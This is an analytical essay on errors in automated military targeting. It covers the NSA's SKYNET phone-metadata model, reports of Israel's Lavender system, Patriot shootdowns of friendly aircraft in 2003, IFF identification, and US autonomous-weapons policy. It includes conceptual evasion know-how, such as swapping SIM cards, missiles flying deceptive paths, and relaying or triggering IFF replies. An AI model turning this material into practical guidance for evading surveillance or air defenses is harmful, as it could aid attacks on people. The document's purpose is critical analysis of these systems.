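The analysts used metadata, which is a phone network's records about calls but not what was said. They covered about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. For each one they calculated 80 features, such as how many different cell towers the phone had used. A second NSA presentation, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists more of the behavior that interested the agency, including round trips from Peshawar to Lahore, overnight stays, visits to airports, phones that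 only receive calls, frequent powering down, and "excessive" swapping of handsets or SIM cards.

A courier has to travel to deliver a message, so travel is a conserved feature. But the phone network records only where his phone goes, and he can leave it at home.

The NSA had seven known courier phones to learn from, and its analysts cross-validated by holding out one phone at a time. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. That assumption does little harm, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the sample would include only about two of them.

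Their first method averaged the features of the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average. In its simplest form, such a method calculates

D = Σ (x_i − c_i)²

where x_i is a phone's value for feature i and c_i is the couriers' average, and flags the phones with the smallest D. It worked badly. To find half of the couriers, the analysts had to accept false alarms on 20% of the other phones. A random forest, the method that combines many decision trees, brought this down to 0.18%. The analysts then added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", keeping only those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008%.

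Both rates look less impressive when applied to 55 million phones, as the next table shows. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that 100 of the phones belong to couriers.

| Training examples | Stated false alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones | Couriers found, of 100 | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known courier phones | 0.18% | 99,000 | 50 | About 1 in 2,000 |
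| The same, plus phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 50 | About 1 in 90 |

For half of the alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 1.1 million. A test on 100,000 phones is too small to measure a rate that low, and the stated 0.008% corresponds to eight phones in the sample. The miss rate is even less certain because it is based on only seven couriers, and half of seven is three or four. If the software found four, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 90%.

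The reported false alarm rates may also be too low. It is unclear from the slides whether the 100,000 comparison phones were also used for training, and software usually does better on examples it was trained on. If the final test included the added phones, part of the improvement came from couriers who were easier to find because the analysts had picked them for their travel.

The NSA ranked the phones and examined the highest-scoring ones. With the added training examples, 21 of the top 500 were already under surveillance, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random 500. The analysts took this to mean they were "on the right track". The ranking seems to have been far better than chance, but being under surveillance is weak evidence that a phone belongs to a courier. By the NSA's figures, about one phone in 800 was already under surveillance, and The Intercept notes that the visible part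 of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service. Some of the 21 may also have been among the added training examples, which the software would score highly.

### The journalist on the slide

One slide identifies the highest-scoring person who had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore as "probably" Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. He ranked first only among people who had traveled to both cities, though people sometimes describe him as SKYNET's top result overall.

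Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to travel to its members and take calls from them, much as a courier does. The Committee to Protect Journalists noted in *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview militants. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan added that he published his interviews openly and that millions of people live in the cities on the flagged route.

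The US government probably suspected Zaidan before SKYNET flagged him, since the slide shows a number from a US terrorism watch list. The NSA declined to explain the listing. Letters found in bin Laden's house treat Zaidan as a journalist whose film al-Qaeda hoped to influence, which fits his own account better than the NSA's label. If he was only a journalist, the software measured his behavior correctly but the NSA misinterpreted it.

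No public record shows that SKYNET's output led directly to a strike. Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarizes a commentary that suggests it did, citing former NSA director Michael Hayden's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". Hayden's remark is about metadata in general. Multiplying an error rate by a population gives the number of false alarms, not deaths. The second presentation also shows a person reviewing the travel reports and setting priorities.

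Outsiders can't rule out a connection either. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, a US court dismissed a case brought by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who said the government was trying to kill him, after the government claimed the evidence was a state secret. The NSA did not tell SPYSCAPE whether it still used the program.

### A SIM card in someone else's pocket

More public evidence exists about strikes on suspects whose phones the NSA was already tracking. The Intercept (2014) interviewed an anonymous former drone operator for the US military's Joint Special Operations Command. A device on the drone imitates a cell tower, makes the suspect's phone connect to it, and locates the phone to within 30 feet. The operator credited this method with stopping terrorists and bomb-making networks, but said strikes that relied on it had "absolutely" killed innocent people too.

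Some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards. Taliban leaders who knew about the tracking would have everyone at a meeting put their SIM cards in a bag, mix them up, and take a different one home. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone crew member who spoke under his own name, also described targets switching phones and SIM cards.

Hiding this way takes almost no effort. A militant needs only a few seconds and someone to swap SIM cards with, whereas a ship's owner has to remove seven eighths of the ship's magnetism to halve the distance at which a mine detects it. Analysts then need much longer to work out who now carries which card.

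The trade also creates a false target, because the old card keeps its history of calls and trips, and whoever carries it next comes under the same suspicion. That person may be another fighter, but the operator said that some targets who didn't know they were being tracked lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. A missile fired at a borrowed phone can kill the borrower, rather than just being wasted as it would be on a plywood decoy.

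This error is hard to notice afterwards. A strike confirms that the phone was there, but in the operator's words, "we don't know who's behind it, who's holding it." If the people reviewing the strike assume the dead person was the suspect, they will record the error as a success.

### What officers told reporters about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), was based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023, the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

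According to the officers, the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong. If that rate applies to the whole list, about 3,700 people were misidentified. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) mentions reported errors involving people who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone number. Inherited numbers create the same SIM card problem, even though nobody is trying to hide. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed sources, reports that the training data included civil defense workers. Software trained on such examples will tend to mark more people like them.

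The 10% is a share of the people marked, while the NSA's 0.18% is a share of harmless phones. Before the war Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 wrongly marked people would be about 0.17% of them. The two systems would then have had almost the same false alarm rate, yet about nine in ten of Lavender's results would have been right and almost none of SKYNET's. The difference comes from how common the targets were, since members of armed groups made up a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's. (If Lavender assessed only adult men, its false alarm rate was several times higher.)

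The features Lavender uses are less certain than the numbers. Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found methods that treat people as suspicious because of whom they know, which chat groups they belong to, or how often they switch phones or move house. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the group cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible.

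The officers said they did not have to examine the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence, and TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes one who told the reporters he had "zero added-value as a human". Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which an officer describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, to make sure the person was male. This check would miss a phone that a militant had passed to his brother, though it would catch one passed to his sister. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, so ten officers could check the whole list in three working days.

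The number of wrong identifications doesn't show how many people died, because not everyone on the list was attacked and strikes could also kill bystanders. Two officers said that early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. Tweakers' *Israël gebruikt AI om doelen in Gaza te selecteren* describes another reported system, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted the army when a marked man entered his home, where a strike could kill his family even if he had been identified correctly.

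### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military disputes this description. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the military said at the time that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and called some of the claims put to it baseless. It told CNN that the system was a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, and that people had to verify that each target met the definitions in international law and further limits in the military's own directives. It also said that it tries to reduce harm to civilians.

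In June 2024 the military published a longer explanation, which names Lavender and describes it as a database that organizes and cross-references intelligence. The military said that appearing in the database is not enough to make someone a lawful target. It denied that its data tools select targets for attack on their own, and said they "do not generate orders for strikes".

Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that a person approves each attack, but they contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a militant. The military describes the checks its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be accurate if officers didn't follow the rules or if the rules changed. The officers had direct knowledge, but their accounts are hard to test because they stayed anonymous. The military has an interest in denying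 unlawful attacks, but it could settle much of this by publishing its error checks.

Little has come out since then that would settle the matter, and nobody has published an independent audit of the 10% figure. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published *Gaza* that year. Sophia Goodfriend's interviews with other intelligence veterans for the London Review of Books support the wider picture of algorithmic targeting but do not verify Lavender's error rate. In late 2026, Ben Daniel argued in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that such systems made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. That claim concerns how the army used its lists, and it could be true even if the lists were accurate.

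In an analysis published in June 2026, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they say the system gives each person a score from 1 to 100 and marks anyone who scores above a threshold. With such a design, an army short of targets can get more by lowering the threshold, without any new information about anyone.

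They also describe positive-unlabeled learning, a method for cases where the only labeled examples are known militants and everyone else is unknown. The NSA had treated everyone else as innocent. In a common version of the method, the software first learns how likely a person with features x is to be one of the known militants, and then estimates

P(militant | x) = P(known militant | x) / c

where c is the share of all militants who are already known. This works only if the known militants are typical of the rest, and militants known from their phones are probably the careless ones. The owner also has to estimate c. If an army thinks it knows half of the militants but actually knows 80%, it will overestimate every person's probability by 60%.

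### When hiding gives someone away

A supporter of these methods could reply that a militant who swaps SIM cards to hide still draws attention, because ordinary people rarely swap them. The NSA's second presentation follows this reasoning and lists swapping SIM cards and turning off phones as suspicious. In Jervis's terms, swapping would be an index, because a real need to hide produces it.

How much such behavior reveals depends on how common it is among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability,

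odds after the evidence = odds before × P(swaps | militant) / P(swaps | civilian)

Take an invented population of 100,000 phone users, of whom 1,000 are militants.

| Situation | Militants who swap | Civilians who swap | Swappers who are militants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1,980 of 99,000 (2%) | 23% |
| War | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 39,600 of 99,000 (40%) | 1.5% |
| War, after militants learn that swapping looks suspicious | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 39,600 of 99,000 (40%) | 0.25% |

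The reply has some merit in peacetime, because swapping raises the probability that someone is a militant from 1% to 23%. That could justify a closer look, though more than three quarters of swappers are still civilians. In the war row, swapping is almost worthless as evidence because civilians have changed their behavior, even though the militants have not. In the last row, a swapper is less likely to be a militant than a person picked at random.

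Civilians in Gaza had many reasons to behave in ways these lists treat as suspicious. People lost phones in the rubble, borrowed relatives' handsets, and moved repeatedly because of the fighting and the army's evacuation orders. The NSA's list also includes overnight trips and a "permanent move", which fit refugees as well as fugitives. A recognizer trained before the war will therefore tend to flag displaced people. Here the attacking army's own operations changed the signal, rather than the opponent as in the earlier cases.

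Power cuts have a similar effect. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes how Gaza lost its electricity supply and much of its phone network, which left people unable to charge their phones and made location data less accurate. In the records, a phone with a dead battery looks like one switched off to avoid tracking, so a system could mistake its owner for someone evading surveillance. Human Rights Watch was concerned about a different tool, which used phone locations to estimate how many civilians were in an area. Dead batteries could make an occupied neighborhood appear empty in those estimates.

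More specific patterns can stay useful for longer. If ten SIM cards go silent at one place and reappear an hour later in each other's handsets, displacement is an unlikely explanation. Phone networks usually record the handset as well as the card, so analysts could in principle detect the trick of mixing cards in a bag. But they would not learn who now held which card, and a drone operator needs to know that. Families who share a few working phones could also produce a smaller version of the same pattern.

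### A second source that doesn't come from the phone

An opponent can defeat all 80 of SKYNET's features with one change. A man who gives his phone to his cousin, for example, changes whose travel, calls and contacts it records. The test for combining sensors is to count the separate changes an opponent would have to make, and by that test the 80 features together are close to a single sensor.

Confirmation from a source other than phone records helps far more. Suppose analysts start with the better SKYNET result, 50 couriers and 4,400 false alarms, and check each name against an informant network that confirms 80% of couriers and wrongly confirms 1% of other people. This leaves 40 couriers and 44 others, so nearly half of the names are right. A second check of the same quality, independent of the first, would leave 32 couriers and probably no false alarms, but would miss 68 of the original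 100 couriers. Suppose instead that the first check also relies on the phone's history and confirms 80% of everyone on the list. This leaves 40 couriers and 3,520 others, so only about one name in 90 is right, the same as before the check.

The former drone operator said US strikes required at least two sources of intelligence, but both often involved NSA data. In Yemen, where his command had almost no informants, it relied on the phone's location and drone video. Video can show that a man is holding a phone or that children are nearby, but it rarely identifies him. A spokesperson for the White House's National Security Council replied that US assessments "are not based on a single piece of information" and draw on a variety of sources. She would not say whether the government ever ordered strikes without human informants.

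The confirmation was missing in Yemen because there was no one on the ground to ask, not because time was short. The operator said it could take 18 months or longer to get from gathering intelligence to a strike, compared with the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer described. Informants can also be wrong, since they may lie for money or to settle a feud, but a militant can't fool them by trading SIM cards.

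Phone records have been most useful for following people whom analysts already had reason to watch. The CIA used calling patterns to track an al-Qaeda courier, who led the agency to bin Laden's house. A mistake at that stage would have wasted some surveillance, but the same mistake in a list of people to attack can kill an innocent person who only moved house and borrowed a phone. Some legal proposals would bar autonomous weapons from targeting people at all.

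## Patriot in 2003: flight path and identification codes

An air defense crew may have one minute to decide whether an approaching object is a missile or a friendly aircraft. The crew relies mostly on how the object moves and whether it answers a coded radio challenge from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

Flight path and identification codes both failed as signals during the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen. Nothing in the published findings suggests that Iraq had tampered with either signal.

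### Recognizing an attack by its motion

A missile has to fly toward a ship to hit it, and radar can detect this without any picture of the missile. If an object is at distance R, and its course differs by an angle θ from the straight line to the ship, it will pass the ship at a distance of

d = R · sin θ

An object 6 kilometers away whose course is half a degree off will pass within about 50 meters. At 300 meters per second, it will get there in 20 seconds. If its course were 20 degrees off, it would pass about 2 kilometers away.

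The Phalanx, a gun the US Navy has used since 1980, works on this principle. Once a person switches on its automatic mode, it fires at anything that approaches fast enough on a path that will bring it close enough to the ship. C-RAM, a land version the US Army sent to Iraq in 2005, protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. A mortar shell normally has no engine or steering, so gravity and air drag determine its path, and a radar that tracks it briefly can calculate where it will land.

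Such guns got automatic modes early because a person has only 20 seconds to decide, and because the signal is a conserved feature at short range. At that range, a missile that turns away to look harmless will miss. False alarms should be rare because few friendly objects fly straight at a ship at 300 meters per second. The US directive on autonomous weapons exempts local defense of this kind.

Patriot covers a much larger area, in which friendly aircraft come and go all day. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which a person has to authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with over 35 years' experience of the system, accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step. But Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system that was designed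 to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space and did not have to distinguish them from returning friendly aircraft.

### One minute to identify a Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend when the missile struck at about 18,000 feet.

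The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly at the battery. The object did not reply to an IFF challenge, so the crew fired in self-defense, as its rules allowed.

Patriot's computer had chosen the symbol by comparing the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. These covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research center, notes that there was no perceived threat from such missiles in the region.

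The crew could check very little in the minute it had. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. It had no access to the wider air picture, which might have shown a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The IFF challenge also added less information than it seemed to, because the computer already counted the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile.

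The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the flight, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during its mission. If the power failure disabled every mode, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the Tornado, though the inquiry lists the missing codes as a contributing factor.

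Waiting would probably have helped, because the inquiry expected the computer to reclassify the Tornado as its path changed. Suppose a battery stands 1 kilometer to the side of an aircraft's path to the runway. When the aircraft is 20 kilometers away, its course is only 3 degrees off the line to the battery. At 5 kilometers, the difference is about 12 degrees. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second takes one minute to get from the first point to the second. A crew that waits that minute has much better evidence, but if the object is a missile, it arrives 20 seconds later. The Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

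Investigators and analysts disagree about the main cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, the radio that answers IFF challenges, and found no negligence. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown. The British list of several causes is more convincing because, by its account, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot and a delay probably would have too.

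The mistake was also foreseeable. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites evidence that tests had already shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the problem or include it in operators' training.

### Flying like something harmless

Narrower criteria protect friendly aircraft but are also easier for an opponent to avoid meeting. Suppose a missile 60 kilometers from a battery flies toward a point 3 kilometers to one side, then turns toward the battery when it is about 10 kilometers away. Until it turns, it appears set to pass 3 kilometers from the battery. The detour adds less than half a kilometer to its flight, ignoring the width of the turn. At 300 meters per second, the crew has about 34 seconds left after the turn. A missile's course is therefore easy to change until the last few seconds of flight,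 when a Phalanx fires and changing course becomes hard.

Other signs of harmless flight are also easy to fake. An attacking aircraft can climb, or follow an airline route at an airliner's speed, if its pilot accepts that radar will detect it sooner.

People can also misread a flight path that the sensors measure correctly. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

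Ding attributes much of the confusion to the display, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings from different times, on paper or in their heads. An engineer on the project had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Another possible cause is that the system reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so a query for the old number returned data on a plane that really was descending. The crew made the wrong decision even though they had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, much longer than the Patriot crew had.

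### The F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

Two days after Patriot shot down the Tornado, one of its radars locked on to another friendly aircraft, a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

In late 2004, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, summarized its findings on the April 2 shootdown of a Navy jet. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command center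 ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley gives a different account of the last step. After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. Radar interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile where there was none. The officer directing the batteries said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the missile, found the F/A-18 instead.

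The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. They may describe the same order, since in automatic mode an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. Hawley, who led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, explains how a precaution could fail, but he published his account 14 years after the event. In both accounts, the people involved acted on a false classification that they had no good way to check.

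If Hawley is right about the interference, the second battery's report may not have confirmed the first. Ding explains that when neighboring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. Suppose each battery produces a false track for one aircraft in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both batteries will report the same aircraft as a missile only once in a million. If interference causes the false tracks, both will do so about once in 1,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence.

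### A question only a friend can answer

Flight path is evidence of what an object is doing, while IFF is supposed to show whose side it is on. In an encrypted system, the ground station sends a number c that changes each time. The aircraft's transponder combines it with a secret key K and sends back

r = F(K, c)

The station does the same calculation and checks that the results match. An enemy without the key must guess. If r can take 16 values, each guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, but five correct guesses in a row happen only about once in a million. An unencrypted code such as Mode 1 lacks this protection, because anyone who overhears the reply can repeat it.

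An opponent who can't calculate the reply may still be able to get one from a captured transponder, which will answer as a friend if it still holds its key. Changing the key every day limits the damage to one day, but at each change a crew may load the wrong key or none at all. The system's owner may not notice a capture until an enemy aircraft has used the stolen key.

An enemy aircraft could also relay the challenge to a friendly aircraft and send back its reply. Encryption doesn't prevent this, but the delay can reveal it. If the two aircraft are 30 kilometers apart, the signal travels an extra 60 kilometers there and back, which adds 200 microseconds. A station that calculates distance from the reply time will therefore place the aircraft 30 kilometers beyond its radar echo. This check works only if the station compares the two distances and the enemy can't predict the next challenge.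 It is weaker when the two aircraft are very close together.

An opponent can also exploit a transponder without faking a reply, because each answer to a challenge reveals the aircraft to anyone listening. During the Vietnam War, the United States did this with equipment code-named Combat Tree, installed in some F-4 Phantom fighters. North Vietnam's MiG fighters carried Soviet-made transponders so that their own side could recognize them on radar. Combat Tree picked up the transponders' replies and could also send the challenge that triggered them. American crews could then identify a MiG from far away, when they might otherwise have had to get close enough to see it.

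Combat Tree gave pilots direct evidence that an aircraft was an enemy, which a missing IFF reply can't provide. North Vietnam could have defeated it by switching off its MiGs' transponders, but its controllers and missile crews would then have had more trouble telling their own aircraft from American ones. The MiGs needed this protection from friendly fire, so the signal was partly conserved. Modern encrypted transponders are harder to trigger because they are designed to answer only valid challenges, but an enemy can still detect their replies. Pilots over enemy territory therefore have a reason to switch IFF off, which adds to the number of friendly aircraft that don't reply.

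### How little silence proves

Suppose one of 1,000 aircraft in the air is an enemy, and 2% of the friendly aircraft fail to reply because of faults, wrong codes or switches left off. About 20 friendly aircraft are then silent along with the enemy, so only one of the roughly 21 silent aircraft is hostile.

A valid reply is much stronger evidence. If an enemy has a 1% chance of producing one, about one in 98,000 aircraft that reply is hostile. But if the enemy has captured a working key, that rises to one in 980, almost the same as for an aircraft picked at random. The reply then no longer helps distinguish that enemy from a friendly aircraft.

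The value of silence depends on how reliable the transponders are and on how many enemies are flying, as the following invented cases show.

| Situation, with 1,000 aircraft | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Silent aircraft that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 enemy, 2% of friends fail to reply | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 enemy, 0.2% of friends fail to reply | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 300 enemies, 2% of friends fail to reply | 14 | 300 | 96% |

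A rule to fire at silent aircraft might be defensible in the last case, but Iraq in 2003 was much closer to the first. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. If 2% of those flights had failed to reply, 820 would have been silent, or about 91 for each missile. The actual failure rate is not public. The board said only that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

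Combining silence with motion helps if the motion criteria are narrow. Suppose 5% of friendly aircraft match a broad missile profile as they come in to land. About one of the 20 silent friendly aircraft will then match it, so a silent object that fits the profile is hostile only about half the time. If a narrower profile matches just 0.5% of friendly aircraft, that figure rises to about 91%, provided it still matches the enemy. This is the argument for the British inquiry's recommendation.

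Even then, errors remain likely in a long campaign. If 2% of 41,000 flights are silent and 0.5% of those match the narrow profile, about four friendly flights will still look like missiles to Patriot. There were actually more opportunities for error, because many batteries could observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

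Patriot wrongly shot down about one in 20,000 coalition flights. But Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The 18% figure is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to trust an alarm. Ukrainian crews can often fire at every suspected drone, but Patriot crews can't fire at every suspected target because a wrong shot may kill a friendly pilot.

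### What changed after the shootdowns

According to The National Interest's *Fact*, US commanders immediately barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it worked more reliably. An enemy can copy an unencrypted code, but Iraqi jets never counterattacked, so copying was a smaller danger than friendly aircraft failing to answer IFF queries.

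The Air Force also took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defense. Hawley says that a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get that approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defense was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

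The longer-term changes gave crews more information to check. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links to higher headquarters and software that better identifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors. The Army also began teaching crews to question the computer's classification. But Hawley reports that similar mistakes kept happening in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He thinks training remained too short for people to supervise such a system reliably.

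The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. An aircraft that follows the right route is probably friendly, so the route works like a password. An opponent with radar can watch the route and copy it, so commanders have to change it, and every pilot and battery crew has to learn the new one.

### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

Recent shootdowns have involved other weapons, and in some cases a person seems to have made the mistake that people feared a machine would make. On December 22, 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

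The largest recent loss came on March 2, 2026, local time, the third day of the US war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks by aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the error. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as friendly-fire losses.

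Ground-based missiles were suspected at first, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, according to people familiar with the case. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, who say that one pilot fired three missiles. They say Kuwaiti forces were on edge after a drone had killed six US troops, and fired after seeing the jets approach on radar. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti fighter's role while it investigated.

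If that account is correct, this time people also treated flying toward the defender as a sign of attack, so banning automatic fire would not have prevented the incident. A former US Air Force pilot called it "perplexing", because allied pilots train in procedures meant to avoid such mistakes.

Allies still struggle to share what their radars detect. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, an opinion piece on the 2026 war, says each country had its own air picture and none could see the others' quickly or accurately enough to coordinate fire. The Defense Science Board described much the same problem among US systems in 2005, writing that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The opinion piece doesn't establish that separate air pictures caused the losses over Kuwait.

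Friendly fire may also have brought down an American F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. CENTCOM is investigating that possibility, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). The pilot ejected and was in good condition after his rescue near Oman, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*.

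## Pentagon Directive 3000.09: from countermeasure tests to permission to deploy

Before Patriot shot down the Tornado, tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army sent it to Iraq without fixing the problem. A test protects people only if its results affect the decision to use the weapon. In the United States, the main rules connecting test results to that decision for autonomous weapons are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive binds the US military, but it is not a law, and the Pentagon can change it without Congress.

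### An overdue update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to June 5, 2026, which made the deadline September 3. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discussed what it should change.

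No updated directive was public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it, but it published both earlier versions. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update may contain. It requires AI systems to be reliable, meaning that they perform as required "under given conditions", and robust, meaning that they maintain their performance in varied circumstances, including some their designers did not intend. Robustness is closer to what a recognizer needs when trucks change color, but neither definition covers an opponent who searches for the circumstances in which the system performs worst.

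The same memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, so the update could make approval easier as well as make tests more demanding. It also calls for standard methods of testing AI by early October, and for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Agencies may classify the methods, which would prevent outsiders from judging how well the tests represent an opponent.

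CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets. Under the 2023 definition, a program that only lists targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if they look at each name only briefly, as the officers described doing with Lavender.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), already required tests against an opponent who adapts. The 2023 version explains more specifically what that means, but sets a less absolute standard for the test results.

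| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | "adaptive adversaries" | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| What tests and training must achieve | "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| AI software | No separate requirement | Must be robust and quick to reprogram |
| Monitoring in service | No requirement | Required, to find changes that call for more tests |
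| Supervised local defense without senior review | May not select people as targets | May select only materiel, meaning equipment |
| Drone that loses its radio link | A semi-autonomous drone may not choose new targets | No separate rule, but a drone intended to choose them has an autonomous mode |

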